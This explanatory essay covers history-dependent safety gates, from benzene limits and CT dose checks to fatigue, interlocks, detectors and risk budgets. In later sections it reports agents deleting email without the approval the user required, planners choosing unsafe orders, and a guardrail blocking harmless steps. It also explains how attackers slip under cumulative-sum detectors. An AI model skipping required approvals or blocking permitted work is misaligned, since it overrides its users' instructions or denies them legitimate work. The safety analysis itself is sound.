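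An old benzene rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, shows how such limits interact. Under the rule, which has since been made much stricter, a worker's average exposure over eight hours could be at most 10 parts per million (ppm). Exposure could go above 25 ppm for up to ten minutes of the shift, but never above 50 ppm.

An average of 10 ppm over 480 minutes allows a total exposure of 4,800 ppm-minutes. Ten minutes at 50 ppm use 500 ppm-minutes, so the air must average no more than about 9.1 ppm for the rest of the shift. If the eight-hour limit were the only one, a worker could reach the total in less than five minutes at 1,000 ppm.

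The eight-hour count restarts with every shift, which would be dangerous if the limit allowed lasting damage each day. The *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* from ACGIH, an American association that recommends exposure limits, therefore defines its eight-hour limit as a level to which nearly all workers can be exposed every day of their working lives without harm.

OSHA's construction-site rule *Gases, vapors, fumes, dusts, and mists* allows an employer who cannot measure a concentration instantly to use a 15-minute average in place of the ceiling. A brief peak can then exceed the ceiling without appearing in the result.

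### Warnings on CT scanners

In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals about overexposures from CT scanners. Over 18 months, a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the expected radiation dose during brain perfusion scans, which image the same part of the brain many times to follow the flow of a dye. Some patients had lost patches of hair. The hospital had stored the wrong settings in the scanner, so staff who followed the normal procedure repeated the overdose with each patient. The FDA later found similar cases at other hospitals.

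The industry responded with the Dose Check standard, NEMA XR 25, which has two thresholds. The "notification value" applies to each planned scan. If a scan would exceed it, the operator sees a message beforehand and must confirm or change the settings, as *Notifications and alerts in patient dose values for computed tomography* explains. The "alert value" applies to the dose accumulated at one place on the body during the examination, including the scan about to start. To continue past an alert, the operator must enter a name and can record a reason.

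Suppose the notification value is 80 milligray (mGy), the alert value is 1,000 mGy and each scan delivers 75 mGy to the same place. No scan triggers a notification, however often the operator repeats it. After 13 scans the total is 975 mGy, and the alert appears before the fourteenth. At the Los Angeles hospital, where patients received 3,000 to 4,000 mGy, an alert value of 1,000 mGy would have produced a warning during the first overdose.

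The thresholds have to suit the scans a hospital performs. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 1.b*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recommends that a hospital team set the alert value when it accepts a new scanner, and set or confirm notification values when it reviews its scanning procedures. The total restarts with each examination, so a patient can still have many examinations without triggering an alert. *Challenges Associated with Effective Implementation of CT Dose Check Standards* describes separate software that tracks a patient's cumulative dose, but only after the scans, too late to prevent them.

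Dose Check warns operators but lets them continue, because a large patient needs more radiation for a usable image and a patient who may be having a stroke can't wait for a committee to raise the limit. But an operator can also confirm a mistake. Low thresholds make this more likely, because staff who see many warnings about justified scans may start to confirm them all. It is unclear how often operators continue past a warning without checking the settings, so the standard's existence is weak evidence that it prevents overdoses.

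### Metal fatigue

A metal part can crack under repeated loads that are each far too small to break it. Engineers usually estimate the damage with Miner's rule. If a part would fail after *N* cycles of a given load, each cycle uses up 1/N of its life. For a mixture of loads, they add the fractions:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …,

where each *n* is the number of cycles so far at that load. The rule predicts failure when *D* reaches 1.

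Suppose a part can survive 100,000 cycles of a heavy load or 1,000,000 cycles of a light one. After 40,000 heavy cycles, *D* is 0.4. If 600,000 light cycles follow, they add 0.6 and bring *D* to 1. Rest does not lower *D*, so this budget does not refill the way a token bucket does. When the budget runs out, the owner has to replace the part or stop using it.

Miner's rule needs very little memory because a gate can store *D* as a single number and add to it after each cycle. But this works only if a given cycle does the same damage whenever it occurs, and *Investigation of Fatigue Damage to Welded Joints under Variable Amplitude Loading Spectra* says there is extensive evidence against that assumption. According to Engineers Edge, an engineering reference site, a heavy load can start a crack within a few cycles, whereas under a light load most of a part's life passes before a crack forms.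 So if the heavy cycles come first, the light ones may enlarge an existing crack from the start.

The "damage curve" method, which Manson and Halford developed at NASA, takes the order into account. If a part goes through a fraction n₁/N₁ of its life at one load and then changes to another, the method predicts that the remaining fraction at the new load is

n₂/N₂ = 1 − (n₁/N₁)^p, where p = (N₁/N₂)^0.4.

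For the part in the example, the order makes a large difference:

| Order of loads | Remaining life by Miner's rule | Remaining life by the damage curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 heavy cycles, then light | 600,000 light cycles | About 306,000 light cycles |
| 600,000 light cycles, then heavy | 40,000 heavy cycles | About 72,000 heavy cycles |

If the damage curve is right, the part that starts with heavy loads fails when *D* is only about 0.71. The other part lasts until *D* is about 1.32, so replacing it at 1 would waste some of its life. A gate that stored only *D* could not distinguish the two cases.

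Engineers know about this problem, but most still use Miner's rule. Fatemi's *Variable Amplitude Loading* lists the objections to the rule and gives simplicity as one reason it is popular. More complicated rules are not reliably better, and they require the order of the loads, which a designer often cannot predict.

The usual remedy is a safety margin, such as replacing a part when *D* reaches 0.5 instead of 1. In the example, this would be early enough whichever load came first. But in tests with irregular loads, parts have sometimes failed after a tenth or less of the life that Miner's rule predicted. Manufacturers therefore also test important parts under realistic sequences of loads, and operators inspect them often enough to find a crack before it becomes dangerous.

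## What if the order or timing of commands does the damage?

A limit on a total can miss this danger, because commands that cancel out in the total can still add energy to a machine. A gate often needs to track energy instead when timing matters, but it may need to track only the positions of a few switches or valves when order matters.

### Small pushes in step

Suppose a 10 kg mass on a frictionless spring swings back and forth once per second when nothing pushes it. A gate lets a motor push the mass in either direction with at most 5 newtons (N), about the weight of half a litre of water.

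The swing rate is ω = 2π, or 6.28 radians per second, so the spring's stiffness is k = mω², or 395 N per metre. A steady push of 5 N moves the mass 5 / 395 metres, about 1.3 cm. Now let the force vary smoothly between 5 N one way and 5 N the other, in step with the mass's motion. The swing, measured from the middle to the furthest point, grows by

F / (2mω) = 5 / (2 × 10 × 6.28) ≈ 0.04 metres per second.

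The table compares the two patterns after ten seconds.

| | Held steadily | In step with the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pushes, counting direction | 50 N·s | 0 |
| Sum of the pushes, ignoring direction | 50 N·s | 32 N·s |
| Displacement | 1.3 cm | 40 cm |
| Energy in the mass and spring | 0.03 joules | 31 joules |

The steady force looks worse under either way of adding up the pushes, but the other pattern moves the mass thirty times as far. The rudder reversals on American Airlines Flight 587 also caused damage because they came in time with the plane's swing.

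A change in timing can make a large difference. If the force alternated twice per second instead of once, the mass would never move more than about 1.3 cm. But a gate can't prevent large swings by banning only one frequency. A motor that abruptly reverses its 5 N push every 1.5 seconds still does so at the right point of every third half-swing to add to the motion, and the swing grows by 1.7 cm per second.

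Real structures lose energy as they move, so the swing eventually stops growing. Engineers describe the loss by a damping ratio, ζ, which is 0 for a system that swings forever and 1 for one that just returns to rest without swinging. With a smooth force in step, the swing levels off at

F / (2ζk).

That is 63 cm for a lightly damped structure with ζ = 0.01 and 13 cm for one with ζ = 0.05. Abrupt reversals can move the structure somewhat farther than a smooth force. For ζ = 0.01 they can reach 81 cm, the most that any sequence of 5 N pushes can achieve.

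A designer could limit each push based on this worst case. To keep the swing within 10 cm whatever the timing, the gate would have to cap the force at about 0.6 N. It would then block the steady 5 N push, which moves the mass only 1.3 cm.

### Keeping an energy account

The mass gains energy only while the force acts in its direction of motion. Over a short time Δt, a force *F* on a mass moving at velocity *v* adds

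F × v × Δt

joules. If the force opposes the motion, the product is negative and the mass loses energy. A gate with a velocity sensor can keep a running sum of these products. To keep the swing within 10 cm, it refuses any push that would take the sum above ½ × 395 × 0.1², or about 2 joules. Pushes in step use up this budget in two and a half seconds. After that, the gate still permits pushes against the motion, which slow the mass and lower the sum.

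If the mass starts at rest, its energy never exceeds the sum, because friction can only remove energy. "At most 2 joules" is therefore an invariant. Friction also makes the sum too high over time, so the gate may eventually block harmless pushes. A gate that measures position as well as velocity can avoid this by calculating the energy directly.

#### The passivity observer

In 2002, Blake Hannaford and Jee-Hwan Ryu used an energy account to control haptic devices, which are motorised handles that let people feel simulated objects. To simulate a hard wall, a computer measures the handle's position, perhaps a thousand times per second, and pushes back like a stiff spring. Because each force depends on a slightly old reading, it is a little too weak while the hand presses into the wall and a little too strong while it comes back out, so the wall returns more energy than it received.

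Suppose the wall has a stiffness of 10 N/mm, and a hand moving at 0.1 m/s presses 2 mm into it. With a reading every millisecond, the surplus is about 0.002 J per contact, a tenth of the energy stored in the spring. Each force may be within the motor's limit, but the surplus can build up over repeated contacts until the handle shakes.

Hannaford and Ryu's "passivity observer" sums force times velocity, counting energy that flows into the simulated object as positive. A real wall cannot return more energy than it received, so the sum should never fall below zero. When it does, a "passivity controller" adds enough damping to absorb the excess. If the sum is −0.002 joules and the handle moves 0.1 mm before the next reading, the controller has to add an opposing force of 20 N. At a tenth of that speed it would need 200 N, which may exceed what the motor can supply. The controller would then have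 to absorb the rest of the excess later.

Hannaford and Ryu tested the method on a haptic device called Excalibur, which remained stable with simulated walls stiffer than 100 N per millimetre, or with delays of 15 milliseconds. The method needs little computation and no model of the device. Its weakness is that energy absorbed earlier can offset a later release. If a simulated object has absorbed 5 joules, the observer will not intervene until the object has returned all 5, even if it does so in one burst.

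#### Energy tanks

Robot designers turn this credit into a deliberate budget called an energy tank, which is a number in the robot's software. The controller can add energy to the robot's motion only by drawing on the tank, and energy the arm gives back, for example when it brakes, can refill it. When the tank is empty, the controller can slow the arm but not speed it up. If an arm starts at rest, behaves like a 4 kg mass and has its weight balanced separately, a budget of 2 joules limits its speed to 1 metre per second.

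An energy tank resembles a token bucket, except that returned energy, rather than the passage of time, refills it. It needs a maximum for the same reason the bucket does. Without one, a robot that had braked many times could release all the recovered energy in a single blow.

A low energy budget limits how hard the robot can hit someone, but a sharp tool can injure with very little energy. Suppose a blade cuts skin when the force reaches 20 N, after pressing the skin in by 5 mm. If the force rises evenly, this takes ½ × 20 × 0.005 = 0.05 joules, a fortieth of the 2-joule budget. A hot soldering iron can injure with even less, since it only has to touch the skin.

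A robot can also release energy that it did not supply. Sliding a 2 kg pan off a shelf takes about half a joule, but the pan hits the floor with almost 30 joules after falling 1.5 metres. The difference can be even greater with switches and valves, because turning one can take little effort however much current or steam it controls. Tracking only the energy used by the motor that turns a valve would not reveal the danger.

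### Interlocks

An interlock permits a command only when other parts of the machine are in the right position. For example, an interlock may allow the disconnector to move only after the right breakers have cut the current.

Suppose all the breakers are closed and a controller sends three commands: open the first breaker, move the disconnector, close that breaker. The commands can arrive in six orders, which a count of commands can't distinguish. Only two orders are safe: the one just given, and close, open, move, where the "close" command does nothing because the breaker is already closed. Puys and colleagues' filter would let through only these two sequences in full. Their rules can also forbid setting a device to the position it is already in, which would leave only the first sequence.

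The filter can check the breaker's position to tell whether it is safe to move the disconnector, so it doesn't need to store the order of the commands. Some electrical installations enforce the same rule without a computer. The key that unlocks the disconnector stays trapped in the breaker until someone locks the breaker open.

A filter must also not delay urgent commands. Each comparison in this filter's rules takes a fixed time, so 1,000 comparisons of one microsecond each would delay a message by at most a millisecond. Puys and colleagues report no measurements, so the filter's speed in a real substation is unknown.

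Their rules also ignore the time between messages. A breaker typically takes tens of milliseconds to open, but the filter can record it as open as soon as the "open" command passes. If "move the disconnector" arrives one millisecond later, the filter will permit it even though current may still be flowing. The designer can prevent this by making the filter wait for a reading from the breaker itself, or by adding a short lockout after each "open" command.

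### Learning the normal order

Someone has to write an interlock's rules, and a large plant may need a great many. Some researchers instead record a plant's messages and look for sequences that differ from the usual ones. Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Message Sequences for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, describe four ways to cause damage with messages that are each valid:

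| | Damage to the controller | Damage to the physical process |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Sending "start program" while the program is already running, which crashes some controllers | Closing a steam pipe's outlet valve and fully opening its inlet valve |
| Wrong timing | Sending so many diagnostic requests that the controller cannot keep up and resets | Opening and closing water valves so fast that pressure surges break the mains |

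Caselli and colleagues produced both kinds of controller failure in laboratory experiments and took the two process examples from earlier publications. The steam example is a doubtful case of harm from command order, because the valves end up in the same dangerous position whichever command comes first. An interlock that stores the position of both valves would prevent that combination. The pressure surges do depend on timing, so limiting how often the valves may move would help.

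#### What the recorded traffic showed

To find out whether normal traffic is regular enough for this approach, Caselli and colleagues recorded messages at three working utilities, each using a different industrial protocol:

- Modbus, at a water treatment plant, for five days.
- MMS (Manufacturing Message Specification), at a gas storage and pipeline company, for one day.
- IEC 60870-5-104, in a gas distribution network, for five days.

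They modeled each connection as a Markov chain in which each kind of message is a state. The program records how often one kind follows another and the usual time between them. It builds the chain from the traffic, so it doesn't need a description of the plant.

The traffic was fairly regular. The Modbus chains had 21 or 22 states, and only 40 to 60 per cent of the possible steps between states occurred. In one chain, 30 steps accounted for 99.8 per cent of the traffic. A chain for two controllers that communicated by MMS had seven states, and eight of its 17 observed steps accounted for 99.99 per cent of its traffic. The IEC 60870-5-104 traffic contained some clear sequences, but long and variable delays made its timing harder to model.

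Random delays also disturbed the order of requests. The Modbus server appeared to run several tasks at once, each requesting its own block of data, and these requests mixed unpredictably. Caselli and colleagues argue that an earlier detector by Goldenberg and Wool, which flags every unexpected step, would have raised many false alarms on this traffic.

Operators also caused irregular sequences. The connection between an MMS server and the main controller had about 280 states and 1,280 observed steps, and many of the steps occurred only once. About half of the operator actions in the plant's log coincided with rare steps. The two periods with the most rare steps coincided with the only two times an operator manually ended the system's alarms, an action that reset several control settings. A gate that refused unfamiliar sequences might therefore block an operator dealing with a problem.

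Caselli and colleagues propose two checks based on these chains. One flags steps that never occurred in normal traffic, to catch wrong orders, and the other flags familiar steps that become much more frequent than usual, to catch wrong timing. They left the detector to future work and did not test the checks on attacks, so the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The study does show that normal traffic has enough structure to make detection plausible.

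The next step in a chain of this kind also depends only on the current message. If an ordinary "read" message comes between the two steam-valve commands, the chain may contain only familiar steps.

#### False alarms

The false-alarm rate matters because these networks carry so many messages. Each Modbus connection in the study carried about two million events a day. If a detector raised a false alarm once in every 10,000 events, operators would receive 200 false alarms a day from a single connection.

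Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues (2022) report in *Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication* that an earlier version of their detector could raise hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day, depending on the size of the system. That version compared each short stretch of traffic with a single model of all normal traffic. Traffic varies with the time of day and the plant's current task, so a normal stretch could differ enough from the average to trigger an alarm.

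Their newer version learns a separate model from each part of the recording, merges those that are nearly the same, and compares new traffic with the most similar one. Havlena and colleagues say this removes almost all false alarms. The detector also gives the operator examples of unexpected message sequences and of expected ones that did not occur, so nobody has to search thousands of messages for the cause.

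But the detector looks only at each message's type and the reason for sending it, not its contents, so it cannot tell a command that opens a breaker from one of the same type that closes it. It may notice unusual switching activity, but it could not enforce the disconnector rule.

Detectors that focus on timing face a similar trade-off. According to *Timing-based Anomaly Detection in SCADA Networks*, they usually have loose thresholds to avoid false alarms, so they can miss attacks that change each interval only slightly. A slight change may be enough to damage a physical process. A smooth 5 N force that completes 1.2 cycles per second never swings the undamped mass more than about 6 cm. Slowing the force to one cycle per second lengthens each cycle by only a sixth of a second, but it makes the swing grow without limit.

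### Unusual sequences and harmful ones

A learned model flags sequences that are new, whereas an interlock based on a proof blocks sequences that would lead to harm. The model may therefore flag an operator's correct response to a rare emergency and miss a harmful sequence that is routine. At the Hamilton clinic, staff usually pressed P after the Therac-25 paused, so a detector trained on their habits would probably have accepted the presses that repeated the overdose.

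The proof is limited too, because it covers only the hazards that the designer described. The disconnector rule would not catch an intruder who is mapping the network before an attack, while a learned model might flag the unfamiliar messages. A gate can automatically refuse a command that breaks a proved rule, since the designer can say what harm would follow. A sequence that the model flags as unfamiliar is usually better reported to a person, unless refusing it is known to be safe.

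*Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems* describes an approach between the two. A program examines recordings of a plant's sensors and actuators and extracts rules about the order in which events must happen. Other software checks new recordings against these rules. In a bottling plant, for example, the program might find that the filling valve never opened unless a bottle was in place. An engineer can read this rule and decide whether it describes a real hazard, which is much harder with a table of probabilities.

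The extracted rules may still reflect coincidences. If the night shift always started pump A before pump B, the program could turn that habit into a rule, and the next operator to start pump B first would set off an alarm. The method produces so many rules that it needs filters to reduce them. The remaining rules describe past behaviour and shouldn't be treated as safety rules until someone checks them against the physics of the plant.

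### Robots that plan with language models

A language model that plans a robot's actions may itself choose a dangerous order. *SafeMind* (2025) tests this with pictures of scenes and written tasks. One set contains 498 tasks with three or four parts, and the model has to work out a safe order. For example, it should fill a pot with water before turning on the stove, so the pot does not heat up empty. Another set contains 750 tasks that state the safety rule, such as pouring oil into a pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove.

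OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 99.8 per cent of the ordering tasks but followed the safety rules in only 61.1 per cent. Across the seven models tested, the rate of following the safety rules ranged from 31 to 64 per cent. It rose to between 59 and 91 per cent when the task stated the rule, which suggests that the models often failed to detect a hazard they could have avoided.

Adding a planning system around the model did not reliably help. *SafeMind* tested five existing systems built on GPT-4o, and their safety rates on the ordering tasks ranged from 15 to 67 per cent. The lowest-scoring system divides a task into smaller goals and plans each one separately. A system with added safety checks, developed for the same study, reached 78.5 per cent on the ordering tasks and 92.5 per cent on the tasks with stated rules. Every system did worst on the stated rules that had a time window, often because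 the model miscounted the steps.

These figures describe written plans that another language model graded, so they do not measure how often a robot would cause harm. *RoboSafe* (2025) tested agents in a simulated household and also found that they struggled with timing. Three agents based on GPT-4o produced a safe plan for only 10 per cent of long tasks with timing rules. A guardrail, also called RoboSafe, raised this to 36.67 per cent. The guardrail worked much better on actions that were dangerous in the immediate situation, such as turning on a microwave with a fork inside. It cut the share of these hazardous tasks that agents carried out from 84 to 5 per cent.

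ThinkSafe, a stricter guardrail that judges each action for potential harm, made the timing results worse, reducing the share of safe plans to 6 per cent. It often blocked harmless steps, so the agents could not finish their tasks.

*RoboSafe* uses three kinds of timing rule: one action must come before another, follow another within a given number of steps, or follow another immediately. The guardrail can insert commands, unlike a gate that can only refuse them. If the agent leaves a stove on for too long, the guardrail inserts the command to turn it off and then returns to the original plan.

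Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may plan better, but counting steps does not require a language model. A gate can enforce "turn off the stove within two steps" with only a counter, permission to send the "off" command, and the correct rule. RoboSafe gets its rules by asking another AI model to infer them from the instruction.

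## What can defeat a gate that keeps a history?

A history-dependent limit works only if the gate's record matches what happened. Part of the history may be in another gate's memory, a restart can erase the record, and small errors can build up in it. Even with an accurate record, tiny chances of harm add up over many commands, and a hostile sender can use up a budget that other people need.

### Split history

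The two heaters overheated their shared water because each gate counted only its own pulses. American pharmacies had the same problem with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant and the main ingredient of methamphetamine made in the United States. Under a federal law passed in 2006, a customer may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, and shops must check the customer's identity and log each sale. When each shop kept its own paper log, a customer who had reached the limit at one shop could start again at the next. By the end of 2012, 19 states were using electronic systems that check a shared database and block any sale that would break the limit.

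GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the audit office of Congress, examined the results. In 2011 the main system, NPLEx, recorded 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000 more, or nearly 3 per cent of all attempts. So it did stop many named buyers from exceeding their limits. But in the three states that had used tracking the longest, police found more and more drug labs, dump sites and equipment:

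| State | Tracking began | Incidents that year | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 442 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 223 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 903 | 2,326 |

Tracking may still have had some effect, since the numbers might have risen faster without it. GAO attributes the rise partly to a new production method suited to small batches and partly to "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits many people to each buy the legal amount and pool it. Ten buyers can collect 90 grams a month, and nothing in any one buyer's record looks wrong.

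Buyers can also use false identities to get past the limit. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy 664 grams, and the system blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams. The group hardly needed the false identities, because eight people each buying 9 grams a month under their own names would have collected 648 grams in the same time.

After the new system began blocking excessive purchases, police in Indiana and Tennessee also found it harder to identify the people behind them. The states' earlier systems had recorded such purchases without stopping them, and officers could use those records to get a search warrant.

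Later evidence is mixed. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against drug ingredients and judged 14 of the measures effective. One study found no change in lab seizures in Oregon and Mississippi after a 2006 federal law limited purchases, while another, covering 32 states, estimated that the federal limits cut seizures of small labs by 33 per cent. A third study found that state restrictions from 2004 to 2006 reduced lab seizures by 36 per cent, but it found no change in consumption or price. After Mississippi began requiring a prescription in 2010, lab seizures fell by at least half, but the price of the drug did not change. Imports from Mexico probably replaced much of the lost local production.

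Queensland, Australia, introduced electronic tracking in 2005. Police found slightly fewer labs until mid-2008 and then more, while arrests for supplying the drug rose. Roche, in *Commentary on Mazerolle et al. (2017)*, argues that by then most of Australia's crystal methamphetamine came from abroad, so a system that tracked local pharmacies could do little and may even have encouraged imports. A shared count can therefore fail even if every buyer gives their real name, because some of the supply never passes through a pharmacy.

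#### Many appliances on one grid

Household appliances can together cause harm in a similar way. A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If demand jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) used models of real power grids to simulate an attacker who takes over many internet-connected appliances and switches them at the same time. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Electrical Engineering* traces the idea to Mirai, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked cameras and other consumer devices. According to Packet Storm's *Appliance Botnet Could Bring Power Grid To Its Knees*, changes in demand within the normal range of air conditioners, ovens and heaters could cause local blackouts, and possibly failures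 that spread across a region. A gate on each appliance would receive only an ordinary command to switch on.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), which added the grid's protections to the simulation. When the frequency drops, for example, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. In their model of a large North American grid, such attacks could split the grid or leave some customers without power, but the protections usually prevented a total blackout. Both results come from simulations, so they depend on how well the models represent real equipment. The 2019 result seems the better guide to a well-protected grid because it includes protections that such grids already have.

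These protections measure the frequency, which reflects the combined effect of every appliance, instead of counting commands. A thermometer in the water likewise measures the heat from both heaters. Each appliance could even measure the frequency at its own plug and stay off while the frequency is low. But the frequency falls only after demand has risen, so this check would come too late for appliances that all switch on in the same second.

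#### Sharing the count

If no sensor can measure the combined effect, the gates need a shared count. Suppose two heaters share a budget with one pulse left. If both gates read the count before either updates it, both will permit a pulse. The program that keeps the count must therefore handle one request at a time and deduct each pulse before it gives permission.

Each gate then depends on a network. If the connection fails, the gate must either refuse every pulse or permit pulses that nobody counts. A designer can reduce this problem by letting each gate draw two pulses at a time from the shared budget. A gate that loses its connection can still use the pulses it has drawn, and the total stays within sixteen. However, those pulses may sit unused while the other heater needs them.

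The check is also no longer local, so to trust the gate on one heater, the owner has to trust the server, the network and the list of registered heaters. If a heater is missing from the list, the heat it adds isn't counted.

### Lost history

A single gate can also lose its record. Suppose the heater's gate keeps its count in memory that needs power. It permits sixteen pulses, the power fails for a second, and the count returns to zero. The gate then permits sixteen more, and the water reaches 96 °C. On the 737 MAX, a brief press of the trim switch similarly let MCAS start again with a full-sized command.

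Storing the count in permanent memory helps if the gate saves the new count before it permits the pulse. If it permits the pulse first, someone who cuts the power before the count is saved gets a pulse that the record does not contain, and can repeat the trick. If it saves the count first, a power cut can only make the record one pulse too high, which wastes a pulse but is safe.

#### Counters that cannot go down

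Someone can defeat a gate with permanent memory by copying its record when the count is 2 and restoring that copy when the count is 16. A digital signature does not prevent this, because the old record is genuine. The gate needs a way to check that a record is the latest one.

Many computers have a security chip with a counter that can go up but never down. A gate can use such a counter as follows:

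1. Before each pulse, the gate saves a signed record containing the new pulse count and the next number in a series.
2. It raises the hardware counter to that number.
3. Only then does it permit the pulse.
4. After a restart, it refuses any record whose number is lower than the counter's.

An old copy now fails the last step. The memory behind such a counter may wear out if it is written too often, so the gate can instead mark four pulses as used in a single write and then permit them one by one. If the gate restarts before permitting all four, the rest still count as used.

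The counter protects the record only until someone replaces the whole gate, because the new gate starts with a new counter. Replacing the device creates a similar problem. A metal part that has used 0.8 of its fatigue life may move to another machine, whose gate has a record of a part that has used 0.1. A record of permanent damage therefore has to follow the part, for example under its serial number, though anyone who can forge the number can still make an old part look new.

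#### Starting from the worst case

A gate without a reliable record can assume the worst state that its rules allow. For the heater, that is 60 °C. If the vessel loses 5 W for each degree above room temperature, the gate can permit one pulse after about 52 seconds. After half an hour, the water can be at most 4.7 °C above room temperature, so the gate can permit fourteen pulses in a row.

The gate must measure elapsed time itself. If it accepts the time from outside, a sender can set the clock forward half an hour and get fourteen pulses immediately. The gate also can't count the minutes it spent without power unless a battery kept its clock running.

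The assumption is less useful when effects last. In a perfectly insulated vessel, the gate would permit no more pulses until someone measured the temperature. For metal fatigue, the worst case is a part that needs replacing. An insulin pump that has lost its record cannot safely stop for four hours, because going without insulin also endangers the patient. It could keep up the background flow and withhold only the larger doses, but the patient may need one of those too.

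#### A rule that no longer has any effect

An AI agent can have the complete record and still fail to act on it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 103 tasks in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In one task, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a long, harmless conversation about other things, the user asks it to continue with the inbox but does not repeat the rule.

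The agent using GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the earlier rule in 12.4 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent when the user repeated the rule. The other four large models tested broke it in 9 to 10 per cent of runs. No attacker was involved, and the rule was still in the conversation.

Shen and colleagues propose storing such rules outside the conversation. A language model extracts each rule, notes when it applies and adds it to matching later tasks. A separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out. It blocks the action if it is forbidden, or first takes a missing step, such as asking for approval. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no failures of this kind in the tests. That is encouraging, but if the true failure rate were 3 per cent, a test of 103 independent tasks would still have about a 4 per cent chance of finding no failures. The program also cannot enforce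 a rule that the language model failed to extract.

### Drift

A gate that calculates the state from past commands adds a small error with each command. Suppose the perfectly insulated vessel also has a cooler, and each cooling pulse removes exactly the heat that a heating pulse should add. The gate has no thermometer and keeps a running balance. If the heating element is 1 per cent stronger than its label, each heating pulse warms the vessel about 0.024 °C more than the gate records.

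After 1,000 heating pulses, each followed by a cooling pulse, the recorded temperature is 20 °C but the water is at about 44 °C. If the gate now permits sixteen heating pulses in a row, the water reaches about 82 °C. If past errors don't fade, an error of *e* per pulse grows to *n* × *e* after *n* pulses, with no upper limit.

In the vessel that loses heat, each error fades along with the heat that caused it. If pulses come every 50 seconds, 94.2 per cent of the excess heat remains from one pulse to the next. Just after a pulse, the total error approaches

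e × (1 + 0.942 + 0.942² + …) = e / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 17e.

For the element that is 1 per cent too strong, this is about 0.4 °C, so a half-degree margin is enough no matter how long the heater runs.

An error in the cooling rate matters more. If the vessel really loses 4.5 W per degree instead of 5, the average temperature in this cycle settles at about 64 °C instead of 60 °C.

#### Adding up small discrepancies

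The gate can correct its record with a thermometer, but the thermometer may be faulty, or an attacker may falsify its readings. To detect this, the gate can compare each reading with the value it predicted. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016), published by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such tests into two types. A stateless test raises an alarm if any single difference is too large, while a stateful test adds up the differences and raises an alarm if the total is too large.

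A common stateful test is the cumulative-sum detector. Let *r* be the difference between the latest reading and the prediction, and let δ be an allowance for ordinary noise. The detector starts with *S* = 0 and after each reading calculates

new S = old S + |r| − δ, or 0 if the result is negative.

It raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold.

Suppose the allowance is 0.4 °C and the threshold is 2 °C. If every reading is 0.6 °C off, the cumulative sum *S* rises by 0.2 each time and the alarm sounds at the eleventh reading. A stateless test with a threshold of 1 °C would never trigger an alarm. If a single reading is 1.5 °C off and the rest are accurate, the stateless test triggers an alarm, but *S* rises only to 1.1 and falls back to zero.

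Urbina and colleagues found that stateful tests performed better than the stateless tests that researchers often used. They judged a test by how much harm an undetected attack could do and how many false alarms it raised. This measure is sensible because an attacker who knows the threshold will try to stay just below it. Their experiments used traffic from a working industrial plant, a water-treatment test site and a simulated power grid.

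A patient attacker can still exploit the allowance. Suppose the gate predicts each reading from the previous one, and the attacker makes the thermometer show a rise of 1.99 °C per pulse instead of 2.39 °C. The difference is always 0.4 °C, so *S* stays at zero. The gate permits nineteen pulses, after which the thermometer shows just under 58 °C but the water is at about 65 °C.

The gate could instead predict every reading from the starting temperature and the number of pulses. The difference between prediction and reading would grow by 0.4 °C with each pulse, and the alarm would sound at the fourth. But a prediction that never uses new readings also drifts over a long run and eventually sets off false alarms. A second thermometer that the attacker does not control would solve the problem more directly.

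### Small risks that add up

Suppose each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others. Over 10,000 commands, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A gate that permits every command with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore makes harm more likely than not.

Real failures are rarely independent. If all 10,000 commands would fail for the same reason, such as one cracked part that is either present from the start or absent, the total risk could be as low as 1 in 10,000. If no two commands could ever fail together, it could be 100 per cent. A designer who does not know how the failures are related can use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

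P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

A gate that keeps a history can treat risk as a running total with a budget. If an owner accepts a 1 per cent chance of harm over 10,000 commands, each command may carry a risk of one in a million. The gate can also divide the budget unevenly. One command with a risk of 1 in 1,000 uses a tenth of the budget and leaves enough for 9,000 commands at one in a million.

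The probabilities are hard to find. To be 95 per cent confident that a command fails less than once in a million times, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Most designers have to rely on a model instead, and an error in the model affects every command that the gate counts against the budget.

#### When harm becomes almost certain

The union bound gives the most that the risk can be. Shen and colleagues prove a result about the least. Suppose that at every opportunity to break a safety rule, whatever has happened so far, an agent that has not yet broken it has at least a chance ε of doing so. The chance of getting through one opportunity safely is then at most 1 − ε. The chance of getting through *n* of them is the product of *n* such factors, so the chance of at least one violation is at least

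1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This requires the risk to stay at ε or above after any safe history, but the failures need not be independent. The cracked part does not meet this requirement. After 1,000 safe commands, a crack is less likely than it seemed at the start, so the risk of the next command falls.

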